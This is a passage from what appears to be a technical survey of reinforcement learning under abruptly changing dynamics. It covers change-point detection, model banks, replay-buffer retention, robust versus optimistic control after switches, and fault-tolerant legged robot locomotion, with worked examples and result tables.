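When regimes recur, an agent can store what it has learned and reuse it. Bruno da Silva and colleagues built such a system for discrete states in 2006, and Hadoux and colleagues later added a CUSUM test. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) extended the idea to robots with continuous states. Its algorithm, MBCD, keeps a separate world model, policy and data set for each regime it has identified.

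At each step, MBCD compares how well the current model and each stored model predicted the latest transition, and updates a CUSUM score for each stored model. It also keeps a score for an unknown regime, and this score rises when the current model's errors exceed a preset size. When any score passes the threshold, the agent switches to the stored model or unknown regime with the highest score. If the unknown regime scores highest, the agent creates a new model with an empty data set and starts with a copy of its latest policy.

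The main test used a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, and each model predicted 17 state variables and the reward. The preset error was two standard deviations, and the threshold was 100. Suppose that after a switch, the current model is wrong by three standard deviations on all 18 quantities. The score for an unknown regime then rises by $18 \times (3^2 - 2^2)/2 = 45$ per step and passes 100 at the third step. If a stored model fits the new data with typical errors of one standard deviation, its score rises by $18 \times (3^2 - 1^2)/2 = 72$ per step and passes 100 at the second step, so the agent reuses that model instead of creating another.

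The robot faced headwinds, joint faults and changes of target speed. MBCD and a similar learner with a single model both lost reward when a new regime first appeared. When earlier regimes returned, MBCD was close to optimal almost immediately. It never created a separate model for wind, because wind hardly changed the transitions and one policy worked well enough with or without wind. After a training period, Alegre and colleagues changed the regime every 25 steps. MBCD still earned nearly as much reward as an agent given the best policy for every regime and immediate notice of each switch.

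Alegre and colleagues describe the detection delay as minimal, but their theorem assumes known models, and MBCD learns its models from data. It therefore waits through a warm-up period in each new regime before testing for another change. If the regime changes again during the warm-up, the method can fail. Yang's experiment doesn't test the main advantage of a model bank, which is reusing a model when an earlier regime returns, because each run had only one switch.

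### Jumping between stored policies

A common objection to model banks is that the stored policies may be so different that jumping between them makes the agent's behavior unstable. For instance, a robot might change its gait mid-stride.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give an example in which this happens even though every controller is stable by itself. They simulate a system with two state variables that should stay near zero. In the long run, one controller roughly halves any deviation at each step and another reduces it by about a quarter. But alternating between them at every step makes the deviation grow by about 18% every two steps, or more than 4,000-fold in 100 steps. Each controller can enlarge a deviation before shrinking it, and switching too soon compounds these increases.

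Their remedy is a minimum time between switches. After $t$ steps with any of their controllers, a deviation is at most $5.2 \times 0.78^t$ times its initial size, apart from new disturbances. This factor falls below 1 after seven steps, so waiting that long between switches is enough to keep the state bounded. For $N$ controllers, they prove regret of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$ relative to the best single controller, a weaker benchmark than the one used in dynamic regret. Removing the minimum time led to much larger deviations and more regret when they chose costs that encouraged rapid switching, but made little difference with their other cost sequence.

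The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and that every controller can stabilize the system, and either assumption may fail after a switch. If a motor has failed, the old controller may be unsafe for even seven more steps. In a piecewise-stationary environment with long segments, though, waiting seven steps usually does little harm. Instability is more likely to come from repeated jumps between policies when the evidence is ambiguous. MBCD partly protects against this by resetting its scores after each switch, so it must collect new evidence before it can switch again.

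*Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (Ikemoto, 2025) blends the stored policies instead. The agent has three policies for balancing a pendulum, each trained in simulation with a different combination of mass and friction. It takes a weighted average of their actions, giving more weight to policies whose simulations have recently predicted the real pendulum well. When the mass and friction changed abruptly, the weights adjusted. Once the pendulum was upright and almost still, friction had hardly any effect, so two of the simulations fitted the data equally well. The blend stayed smooth even then, whereas a method that had to choose one policy might have kept jumping between the two.

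Averaging policies is also risky, because if one steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average may steer straight into it. Ikemoto does not guarantee that the blended controller is stable.

### How much old experience remains valid

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the choice between old and recent data to an estimation problem. Suppose an agent estimates a mean from $N$ observations with noise $\sigma$, and a fraction $\rho$ of them come from an old regime whose mean differed by $M$. Using only the latest $w$ observations, of which a smaller fraction $\rho_w$ are outdated, gives a better estimate when $M$ exceeds

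$$M^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w - 1/N}{\rho^2 - \rho_w^2}} .$$

Suppose the agent has 900 observations from before a switch, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, and the window contains $w$ observations, all from after the switch. With 10 new observations, discarding the old ones improves the estimate only if the mean has moved by more than 0.16. With 100 new observations the threshold is 0.053, and with 1,000 it is 0.023. While old observations far outnumber new ones, the threshold is close to $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$, about the smallest change detectable from the new data alone. An agent may therefore do best to keep its old data immediately after a small switch and discard them later.

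The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the old regime may come back. Yang and colleagues tested this case with DreamerV3 on the simulated walker, comparing the full replay buffer, a window of the latest 10,000 transitions, and a buffer that preserves a more varied sample of past experience. The table shows the average return over five runs.

| Change in dynamics | All data | Latest 10,000 | Varied sample |
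|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength alternating between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

When the motors lost half their strength, forgetting old data helped if the change was permanent but hurt if it was temporary. The effect also depended on the size of the change. In a separate set of runs, the window lowered the return by 154 when the motors permanently lost 40% of their strength, but raised it by 68 when they lost 50%. Forgetting under recurring dynamics hurt on a second robot too, and with a second learning algorithm, TD-MPC2. The gain after permanent damage was less consistent, at only 8 ± 15 with TD-MPC2.

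With a detector, an agent can waste less data by clearing its buffer once, at the switch, and then letting it grow. After a permanent loss of half the motors' strength, this gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for the constant window and 220 for the full buffer. When the old dynamics kept returning, however, it gave only 312, compared with 487 for the full buffer. A permanent change and a temporary one can look the same at the moment of the alarm. If there is enough storage, the agent can keep old data but stop training on them, much as MBCD stores its data by regime.

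Yang and colleagues also built a selector that uses only the robot's movements to estimate how much the dynamics changed and how reliably a transition's age indicates that it is outdated. They applied it to recordings of finished runs. In all five runs where the motors permanently lost half their strength, it located the switch to within one episode, but it chose the better buffer in only three. In one of the failures, it correctly estimated the size of the change but estimated that old transitions were no more likely to be outdated than recent ones, although every transition from before the switch was outdated.

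## Whether an agent should act cautiously after a switch

After an alarm, the agent has to keep acting while it sorts its data and relearns. Some researchers think it should act cautiously during this period, but most algorithms with regret guarantees try everything again instead.

### The argument for caution

The argument has five steps:

1. The policy that was best before the switch may do serious harm in the new regime.
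2. Right after an alarm, the agent can't tell which regime holds, or whether anything has changed at all.
3. A robust policy, one chosen for its worst-case return over a set of possible environments, limits the loss whichever regime holds.
4. Following a robust policy all the time wastes reward during long stable periods.
5. Caution should therefore rise at an alarm and fade as evidence accumulates.

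Suppose a walking robot has a fast gait and a slow gait. In the old regime, the fast gait yields a reward of 1.0 per step. In the new regime, a weakened motor makes the robot stumble at the fast gait, and the reward is −4. The slow gait yields 0.4 in both regimes. If $p$ is the probability that the new regime holds, the fast gait's expected reward is $1 - 5p$, so the slow gait is better once $p$ exceeds 0.12.

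If the fast gait instead pays 0.2 in the new regime, its expected reward is $1 - 0.8p$ and the threshold rises to 0.75. The switch is just as abrupt as before, but a robot that puts the probability of a switch at 0.5 should now keep running. Whether caution is justified depends on the agent's uncertainty and the size of the possible loss, so abruptness alone does not justify it.

An alarm doesn't always push $p$ past the threshold. Suppose the detector catches every switch and raises one false alarm per 10,000 steps. If motors weaken about once per 1,000 steps, ten alarms in eleven are real and $p$ is about 0.91. If they weaken once per 100,000 steps, only one alarm in eleven is real, so $p$ is about 0.09 and even the robot that risks −4 should keep running until it has more evidence.

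The example also shows how much reward a robot loses by always being cautious. A robot that always walks slowly earns 0.4 per step, and one that always runs earns the same if the weak-motor regime is active 12% of the time. With that share, a robot that always knew the regime would earn 0.93 per step, more than twice as much as a robot that never changes its gait.

However, large losses tend to be easy to detect. If one stumble is enough to show which gait is right, the running robot loses 4.4 relative to walking slowly and can then use that gait without a cautious phase. Caution is most useful when the possible loss is large but the evidence is weak, for example when the motor current is slightly unusual and the robot has not stumbled yet.

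### Robust MDPs and pessimistic ensembles

A robust MDP replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set, a collection of kernels that might be the true one. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case. If $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the robust value function satisfies

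$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

The robust Bellman equation adds an opponent to the ordinary Bellman equation. The opponent sees the agent's action, then picks the worst distribution in the set. In this version, it chooses separately for every state and action, which keeps the problem solvable by the usual recursive methods but can add pessimism. For example, if exactly one of two motors has failed, the opponent may still combine the worst effects of each failure.

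The worst-case criterion does not use probabilities either. As long as both regimes are in its set, a robust robot walks slowly whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.001. It does so even when the fast gait yields a reward of 0.2 in the new regime, because 0.2 is still less than the slow gait's 0.4. To follow the five-step argument, a robust agent would have to use a small set in stable periods, enlarge it after an alarm and shrink it again as data rule out kernels.

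Robots with neural networks rarely have an explicit set of kernels. A common substitute is an ensemble, several networks that learn the same action values from different random starting points. Where they disagree, the agent probably has too little data. The agent can then rank actions by a lower-confidence estimate,

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the networks' average estimate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between them, and $k$ sets the amount of caution.

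Suppose the robot has taken a few steps since the switch and some networks have begun to adjust. Their estimates of reward per step now average 0.8 for the fast gait, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.4 for the slow gait, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If each gait's score is its mean minus $k$ standard deviations, the fast gait still scores higher at $k=1$ (0.5 versus 0.35), but the slow gait scores higher at $k=2$ (0.3 versus 0.2).

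Immediately after the switch, the same formula can favor the dangerous action it was meant to avoid, because it penalizes disagreement among the networks and so favors familiar actions. The networks' training data include thousands of successes with the fast gait, so their estimates of its value may all be about 1.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The data include fewer examples of the slow gait, and the estimates for it average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $k=2$, the pessimistic estimates are 0.9 for the fast gait and 0 for the slow one, and a larger $k$ widens the gap.

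### BAPR's first design

*BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) turned the five-step argument into a learning algorithm for simulated robots. In the first version, from May 2026, the name stood for "Bayesian Amnesic Piecewise-Robust". The policy was meant to become most conservative just after a detected change and then gradually relax.

The algorithm measures surprise after each round of training. Surprise is high when the average reward moves unusually far, when the ensemble's disagreement jumps, or when a regularization term in the value networks departs from its target. A version of Bayesian online change-point detection turns surprise into a belief about the age of the current segment, and the belief sets the amount of caution:

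$$k = 2 + 0.5\,\lambda_w .$$

Here $\lambda_w$ is the expected age as a fraction of the maximum, minus its recent average, or zero if the difference is negative.

An older estimated segment calls for more caution because the detector allows long segments a much wider range of surprise than short ones. With the published settings, a surprise of 2 is about 20 million times more likely in the oldest segment the detector can represent than in a brand-new one. A switch therefore shifts the belief towards a high age, whereas in an ordinary detector it would shift the belief towards zero. The estimated age is useful as a measure of surprise, but not of the time since the last switch. Caution can also fade without any evidence that the agent has adapted, because if surprise stays high, the recent average rises to match it.

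The change in caution was small. Zhang and colleagues report that $\lambda_w$ stayed below about 0.4, so $k$ rose from 2 to at most 2.2. An increase of that size reverses the ranking of two actions only if they were nearly tied. $k$ enters only the loss that trains the policy network, so it cannot slow the robot during its first steps after a switch and has no effect once training stops.

Value learning repeatedly replaces each value estimate with the reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of what comes next. This update is a contraction if it always multiplies the distance between two sets of estimates by at most a fixed factor below 1, and repeating a contraction makes the estimates converge to a single answer. Zhang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that averaging the updates for several regimes, weighted by the agent's belief, gives a contraction with factor $\gamma$, provided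 the belief stays fixed during each update.

The guarantee can fail if the belief depends on the values themselves. The counterexample has one state and two regimes, which pay $R_1$ and $R_2$ per step, with a gap of $\Delta = R_1 - R_2$. If the agent gives the better regime a probability of $\lambda Q$, where $Q$ is its current value estimate, the update becomes

$$Q \;\leftarrow\; (\gamma + \lambda\Delta)\,Q + R_2 .$$

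Each update multiplies the difference between two estimates by $\gamma + \lambda\Delta$, so the update stops being a contraction when $\gamma + \lambda\Delta \ge 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a gap of $\Delta = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the factor is 1.04, and an error grows about fiftyfold in 100 updates.

$\lambda Q$ can't literally be a probability, because it would soon exceed 1. Keeping it between 0 and 1 stops the growth, but the belief can then become self-confirming. If the two regimes give rewards of 40 and −10, an estimate that starts above 250 climbs to 4,000 and one that starts below 250 falls to −1,000, whichever regime holds. An agent should therefore infer the regime from its observations rather than from how well it expects to do. This is useful design advice but not evidence for caution, because the theorem holds for any fixed amount of caution, including none.

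The experimental evidence for the mechanism was weak. Zhang and colleagues trained four simulated robots under changing gravity, friction and joint damping, and compared BAPR with RE-SAC, a similar learner whose caution stays constant:

| Robot | BAPR, first design | RE-SAC, constant caution |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,369 | 13,133 |
| Ant | 18,095 | 15,902 |
| Hopper | 498 | 462 |
| Walker2d | 317 | 363 |

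BAPR also had a network for recognizing regimes, which RE-SAC lacked, so caution may explain little of BAPR's higher scores on three robots. Removing only the adaptive caution lowered performance by about 9%, which was within the variation between runs. In one run, the detector missed 9 of 22 switches. Too large a penalty slowed recovery.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the Walker2d result suggests that a false alarm can be unsafe, although they argued that it can only make the agent too conservative for a while. When this two-legged robot trips, surprise rises, and the agent becomes conservative just when it needs precise movements to avoid falling. They later found that neither BAPR nor its strongest learning competitor could master the robot under a different set of switches, so the task itself may have been too hard.

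The revised paper drops the mechanism. BAPR now stands for "Belief-Aware Policy Reparameterization", and the controller identifies which of several known motor changes is active and corrects its commands accordingly. Zhang and colleagues say their current claim is not about adaptive conservatism.

The withdrawal removes the first design as support for raising caution after a switch, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. The revised experiments don't compare the new controller with the old mechanism, and they use a different kind of switch, in which some motors reverse direction. After such a switch, a command that was right in the old regime can push a joint the wrong way, and a policy that is safe in every regime may hardly be able to move. Step 3 of the argument assumes that some policy does tolerably well in every regime, as the slow gait does. Zhang and colleagues now point out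 that a single compromise policy may perform worse when regimes need conflicting commands.

### Why regret-minimizing learners are optimistic

UCRL2 and its descendants also consider a set of plausible MDPs, but they act on the best one instead of the worst. The agent then either earns a high reward or collects data showing that its optimistic guess was wrong. A pessimistic agent avoids the actions it is unsure about, so it collects no data on them and may never learn their effects.

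In the two-gait example, the slow gait yields a reward of 0.4 in both regimes, so a robot that retreats to it after a false alarm can't learn from its reward that the alarm was false. Its caution was supposed to fade with evidence, but without any, the robot stays cautious and keeps losing 0.6 per step.

The threshold of 0.12 considers only the next step. Suppose that $n$ further steps remain after it, the regime will not change again, and one step of the fast gait is enough to reveal it. Trying the fast gait once is then worthwhile whenever

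$$p < \frac{0.6\,(n+1)}{0.6\,n + 5}.$$

With $n = 0$ the threshold is 0.12, as before. It rises to 0.60 with 10 further steps, 0.93 with 100 and 0.993 with 1,000. With 1,000 further steps, the robot should therefore test the fast gait even if it is 99% sure that the motor has weakened, because a stumble loses 4.4 once while unnecessary caution loses 0.6 at every step.

This depends on the robot being able to get up again. If a fall ends the run, it also forfeits the 0.4 per step that the slow gait would have earned, and the threshold becomes $0.6(n+1)/(n+5)$, which never exceeds 0.6 however much time remains. If the fall also destroys an expensive machine, the threshold is lower still. Regret bounds for continuing tasks usually assume a finite diameter, so no mistake is permanent. Under that assumption it is reasonable for these algorithms to be optimistic, but that doesn't justify letting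 a real robot test whether it can survive a fall.

Changing environments may call for even more optimism. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, found that drift can mislead a learner into concluding that it is stuck in one state. With two states and two actions, for example, action 1 might stay put at odd steps and change state at even steps, while action 2 does the reverse. The agent can always change state immediately. But if it happens to take action 1 only at odd steps and action 2 only at even steps, it will never observe a change of state and will estimate that both actions always stay put. As its confidence intervals shrink, every MDP consistent with them has a huge diameter.

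Cheung and colleagues widen the confidence sets for the transitions by a fixed amount. The planner can then assume that every action has a small extra chance of reaching the highest-value state, so escape always appears possible and the agent keeps trying to escape. The resulting regret bound has order $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, a weaker rate than the $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ discussed earlier. Ortner and colleagues also widen their intervals, but to allow for outdated data.

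Cautious actions can still reveal which regime the agent is in. A weak motor may leave the slow gait's reward at 0.4 but change how the joints move. Suppose the motor is in fact healthy, and each step of joint data is on average 1.5 times as likely under the healthy regime as under the faulty one. A robot that gives both regimes equal probability after an alarm then needs about five slow steps to bring $p$ below 0.12, so its caution fades as in the five-step argument. Test movements can also help identify the regime, and Nguyen and Huynh's agent combines them with a safe fallback.

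The choice also depends on what the operator wants to minimize. Regret is an average over the agent's experience, so a few bad steps hardly affect it. An operator who must avoid even one serious accident may sensibly accept much higher regret to do so.

### Worst-case planning under drift

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) also propose caution for environments without abrupt switches. In *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, they use the Lipschitz model introduced earlier, in which the agent knows the current rewards and transitions and a limit on how fast they can change, but not how they will change. The agent plans for the worst changes that the limit allows.

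Suppose the fast gait now gives a reward of 1.0, which can fall by at most 0.01 per step, and the slow gait always gives 0.4. Even in the worst case, the fast gait stays better for the next 60 steps. The agent can use the fast gait now, plan to slow down later, and revise that plan when it next sees the current rewards. It plans more cautiously for steps further ahead, and it doesn't need an alarm to do so.

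The same approach works badly for abrupt switches, because a Lipschitz limit loose enough to allow one switch also allows another at every step. The worst-case planner then always walks slowly, which is the permanent caution rejected in step 4. Worst-case planning is easier to justify for slow drift, because a known, low limit on the rate of change rules out most of the bad outcomes. For switches, the agent needs another way to judge when the danger is higher, such as a detector or a known switching probability.

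### Safety constraints and lost reward

Experiments with safety constraints show how much permanent caution can reduce performance. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained simulated robots that lost legs and got them back every million steps. The robots earned reward for running fast but were penalized for exceeding a speed limit. In another task, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button or close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way.

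Coursey and colleagues started from PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the costs. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are established methods that try to keep the average cost below a limit. The researchers also proposed two methods that protect network weights that mattered in earlier regimes. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, while CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights linked to costly behavior.

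| Method | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
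| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

On the running robots, CPO, PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID and Safe EWC cut the constraint cost by 89% to 97% compared with PPO. They earned 22% to 28% less reward on the half-cheetah and about 18% less on the ant. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the robots were rewarded for speed but had to stay under a speed limit. CF-EWC kept the reward high but did little or nothing to reduce speeding.

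On the robot arm, three of the four cost-reducing methods nearly stopped completing their tasks. The mug stood between the arm and its goal, so arms that didn't reach past it rarely knocked it over. The penalties probably taught the agents to stay away from the mug before they had learned to get around it, which is the loss of information that the optimists warn about. CPO did better, with a success rate close to PPO's and a lower average cost, but costs varied so much between runs that the reduction may be due to chance.

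Safety training also affected how much the agents remembered. When an earlier regime returned, the half-cheetah trained with CPO had lost 59% of its earlier gains in that regime, compared with 24% for PPO and 18% for Safe EWC. An agent that forgets how to run safely with a missing leg has to relearn it at the next breakdown, when mistakes are most likely.

These results bear mainly on step 4. The penalties applied throughout and did not rise after a switch. Coursey and colleagues also assume that the agent knows when each change occurs, so their agents never face the uncertainty in step 2. They require safety only on average, which an agent can achieve despite a few serious accidents.

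### A robot that stops trusting its camera

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, built a four-legged robot that normally uses a depth camera to see the terrain, which lets it jump gaps and climb platforms. When glare or an obstruction makes the images unreliable, it ignores the camera and walks more cautiously, using its joint and motion sensors.

The robot has to learn the fallback in advance. In simulation, a "teacher" policy received an accurate map of the ground. The training program hid the map at random times, so the teacher learned to walk with and without it. A second policy learned to imitate the teacher from camera images, estimate its own uncertainty about the terrain, and operate a gate that shuts out bad images. The gate gives the images a score between 0 and 1, closes when the score falls below 0.5, and reopens only at 0.8 or above. The higher threshold for reopening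 makes the cautious mode harder to leave than to enter, which keeps the robot from switching rapidly between modes.

Wang and colleagues then corrupted the images more severely than in training and ran 100 simulated episodes on each of five terrains:

| Terrain | Full system | Without gate and uncertainty estimate | Without practice at blind walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough, flat | 100% | 96% | 0% |
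| Uphill | 99% | 79% | 0% |
| Downhill | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Up stairs | 95% | 73% | 0% |
| Down stairs | 100% | 91% | 0% |

The gate helped, especially on slopes and up stairs, but practice at walking blind mattered much more. This supports step 3, but a fallback limits the loss only if the agent has already learned it. An agent that starts looking for a safe policy after the alarm may find one too late.

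The experiments also show why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger for shutting off the camera. When the robot jumps a gap, the edge leaves the camera's view and the robot's uncertainty about the terrain rises sharply, although the images are fine. A rule based only on uncertainty would shut off the camera in mid-jump. The gate also uses other information, and it stayed open for clean images during jumps.

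Wang and colleagues tested the real robot by covering the camera, shining a flashlight into it, waving a mirror in front of it and artificially degrading the images, with five trials per condition. The robot failed only on stairs under strong artificial motion blur, in two of five trials at 0.5 meters per second and three of five at 1.0.

These results all concern a failing sensor. The dynamics of walking stayed the same, so a gait that worked without vision in training still worked when the camera failed. The gate was also trained on labelled examples of bad images. After a motor weakens, the robot can still see the ground clearly, and blind walking may be as unsuitable as the gait it replaces. Even when the camera fails, blind walking preserves only part of what the robot can do. Wang and colleagues left jumps out of the tests with corrupted images because a robot can't prepare to jump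 a gap it can't see.

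## Robot locomotion

A walking robot's dynamics seem likely to change abruptly, for example when a motor burns out, someone loads a crate onto its back, or the floor turns icy. The piecewise-stationary model fits some of these changes much better than others, and even where it fits, the robot must respond far faster than most of the algorithms described so far can.

### Sorting the changes

Motor failure, an added load and a step onto ice are switches, because the robot's dynamics change within a few control steps and then stay changed for a while. Wear, heating and battery discharge mostly cause gradual drift.

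| Change | Pattern | Size compared with noise | Is the cause hidden? | Trace during normal walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor failure | Switch, often permanent | Large if the failure is complete | Yes, without motor diagnostics | Clear once the gait loads that motor |
| Added load | Switch | Depends on the weight | Not if the robot picked it up itself | Clear, since the legs carry more |
| Ice | Switch, until the robot leaves the patch | Large | Often, though a camera may help | Only when a foot slips |
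| Wear | Drift over weeks or months | Tiny per step | Yes | Weak and slow |
| Heating | Drift over minutes, sometimes ending in a shutdown | Tiny per step | Not with a temperature sensor | Weak at first |
| Battery discharge | Drift over an hour or so | Tiny per step | No, the robot can measure voltage | Weak at first |

Motor problems can also cause drift. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, note that motors often degrade gradually, so a joint may keep moving with less torque or a slower response.

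A robot walking onto ice doesn't quite fit the strict definition of a piecewise-stationary MDP, which requires that the change-points not depend on the agent's actions. The robot reaches the ice by walking there, and it can undo the change by turning back. Chen and colleagues give changing terrain as an example of the process they model, but their model draws segment lengths independently of the robot's movements, so in the model a faster robot would not reach the ice any sooner.

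The condition on segment length is the hardest to judge. A motor that fails may stay broken for the rest of a mission, which is hundreds of thousands of control steps, but the robot first has to avoid falling in the next half second. A body 30 cm above the ground that tips over like an inverted pendulum takes just under half a second to go from 3 degrees off vertical to 23. A controller that runs 50 to 100 times per second therefore has about 25 to 50 steps to respond.

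That is enough time to detect a large change, since the CUSUM test for switch 1 needed only about 16 steps, but far too little to learn a new gait. The simulated walker that did better after forgetting its old data still took tens of thousands of frames to recover, and it could fall any number of times. A real robot therefore has to learn its responses before the switch.

### Inferring the conditions from recent motion

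The main alternative to explicit detection is to train one policy in simulation under many conditions and have it infer the current ones from its recent motion. An influential early version is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for a 12 kg four-legged robot:

1. In simulation, the policy learns to walk while receiving the true conditions $e_t$. These are 17 numbers: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the terrain. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into 8 numbers, $z_t$.
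2. A second network, $\phi$, learns to estimate those 8 numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second.
3. On the real robot the true conditions are unknown, so the policy uses the estimate $\hat z_t$ instead.

With $x_t$ for the robot's state and $a_t$ for its action, the three networks are

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad \hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

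The estimate is possible because the robot's joints don't move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the conditions. Kumar and colleagues trained $\phi$ on walks that used its own early, poor estimates, so that the data included stumbles as well as smooth walking. They trained the policy for 1.2 billion time steps, equivalent to about 139 days of walking at 100 steps per second. This training took a day on a desktop computer.

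The network makes its estimate from a sliding window of the last 50 steps. The policy runs 100 times per second but gets a new estimate only 10 times per second, so after a switch it acts on an outdated one for up to 0.1 seconds. Data from the old regime is gone from the window after 0.5 seconds, about when a tipping robot could no longer recover. The estimate can adjust sooner, because the network can learn to give the latest steps more weight.

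The real robot, with plastic wrapped around its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs using the method. In one recorded run, two of the estimated values shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted as it walked on, similar to the response of a detector that had found a change-point. The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kg, although training had only included loads up to 6 kg. When the adaptation network was switched off and the load exceeded 8 kg, the robot rarely fell but didn't move forward. These indoor tests had only five trials per method.

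The simulations allow a fuller comparison. Kumar and colleagues redrew the conditions about once per second and measured how often each controller succeeded:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| One robust policy, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimate of the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without adaptation | 52.1% |
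| Estimate tuned on trial walks | 41.7% |

Estimating friction, mass and motor strength directly did worse than estimating the 8-number summary, probably because different physical causes can have the same effect on the robot's motion, and a policy can respond correctly without distinguishing between them.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy*, found that earlier methods of this kind produced slow and unstable estimates after a sudden change. Their method, ESCP, trains its network to settle quickly on a steady estimate for each environment, while a second training term stops it from giving every environment the same estimate. It also limits how far back the network's memory reaches, so that old data can't interfere. ESCP adapted ten times faster than the competing methods in a grid world, and it also adapted faster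 on simulated locomotion tasks.

### Four-legged robots with failed motors

Rapid Motor Adaptation was trained only with motor strengths within 10% of normal, so a dead motor was far outside its training range. Later work trains policies on faults directly. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes how this work progressed from recovery after a few kinds of sudden failure to policies that cover many joints, severities and types of fault. It extends the work to robots with an arm, where a weak leg also limits the arm's reach.

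*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a 68 kg robot. A robot this heavy can't avoid falling by taking many quick steps, as smaller ones often do, so the policy also controls how fast the robot steps. In each simulated episode, one random motor weakened at a random moment. Early in training the motor kept a quarter of its torque, and this fraction was reduced towards zero as the robot learned to cope. One network received the identity of the failed motor and learned to evaluate the robot's actions. The policy received only recent sensor readings and learned to reproduce the first network's internal summary.

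Giving the policy two past observations instead of one brought most of the improvement, and longer histories added little. At 50 control steps per second, the second observation adds only 0.02 seconds of history, so the policy can apparently detect a complete loss of torque almost at once.

A partial loss may take longer to show. At the default rhythm of 1.25 strides per second, each leg is in the air for about 0.4 seconds of every stride, or 20 control steps, and a slightly weak knee may hardly matter until the leg has to bear weight. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often responded by walking on three legs, whereas with a hip fault the damaged leg could still help. The real robot kept walking on flat ground after its rear left knee lost power. Gravina and colleagues tested stairs and ramps only in simulation and give no success rate for the real robot.

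Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, used one network to classify the fault from recent motion and then activated a specialist policy for that fault. They compared the specialists with a single policy on a simulated robot with no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg or two failed hind legs. Without a fault, the two performed about equally well. The specialists did better with one failed leg, and their advantage was larger with two, when the robot had to drag its body along the ground. Specialists with 32 units per layer roughly matched a single policy with 128.

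Turrisi and colleagues then switched off legs on a real robot. It crossed rocky ground with all four legs working, dragged itself back over flat ground using only its front legs, and crossed the rocks again on three legs. This was a demonstration rather than a measured comparison. Training specialists also takes many simulated robots, because each specialist learns only from robots with its own fault. They needed more than 16,000 at a time for four conditions, and covering more kinds of fault would require more robots or more sharing between specialists.

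### Whether change-point models are still necessary

Gravina and colleagues' robot keeps walking when a motor fails, even though it has no alarm threshold or restart rule. One could conclude that a policy with broad training and a short memory doesn't need a change-point model.

Detect-and-restart algorithms are largely unsuitable for walking robots, because a robot that deletes what it has learned when a leg fails will fall over. Researchers have instead built the change-point model into training. Kumar and colleagues' simulator redrew the conditions with probability 0.004 per step, so segments averaged 250 steps. Gravina and colleagues gave every episode one change-point at a random time. A policy can learn from such schedules how quickly to discount old evidence. Training with one fixed condition per episode doesn't teach this, as VariBAD's trouble with several segments per episode shows.

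There is also evidence that explicit estimates of faults help. Turrisi and colleagues' specialists are one example, although they have more parameters in total than the single policy, which may explain part of their advantage. Zhang, Wang and Zuo use the last ten time steps to estimate each motor's remaining strength, from 0 to 1, and pass the estimates to the policy. On a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, this gave a return of 36.1, compared with 18.2 for a policy trained on the same faults without the estimates. On a two-legged robot, the returns were 52.1 and 16.9.

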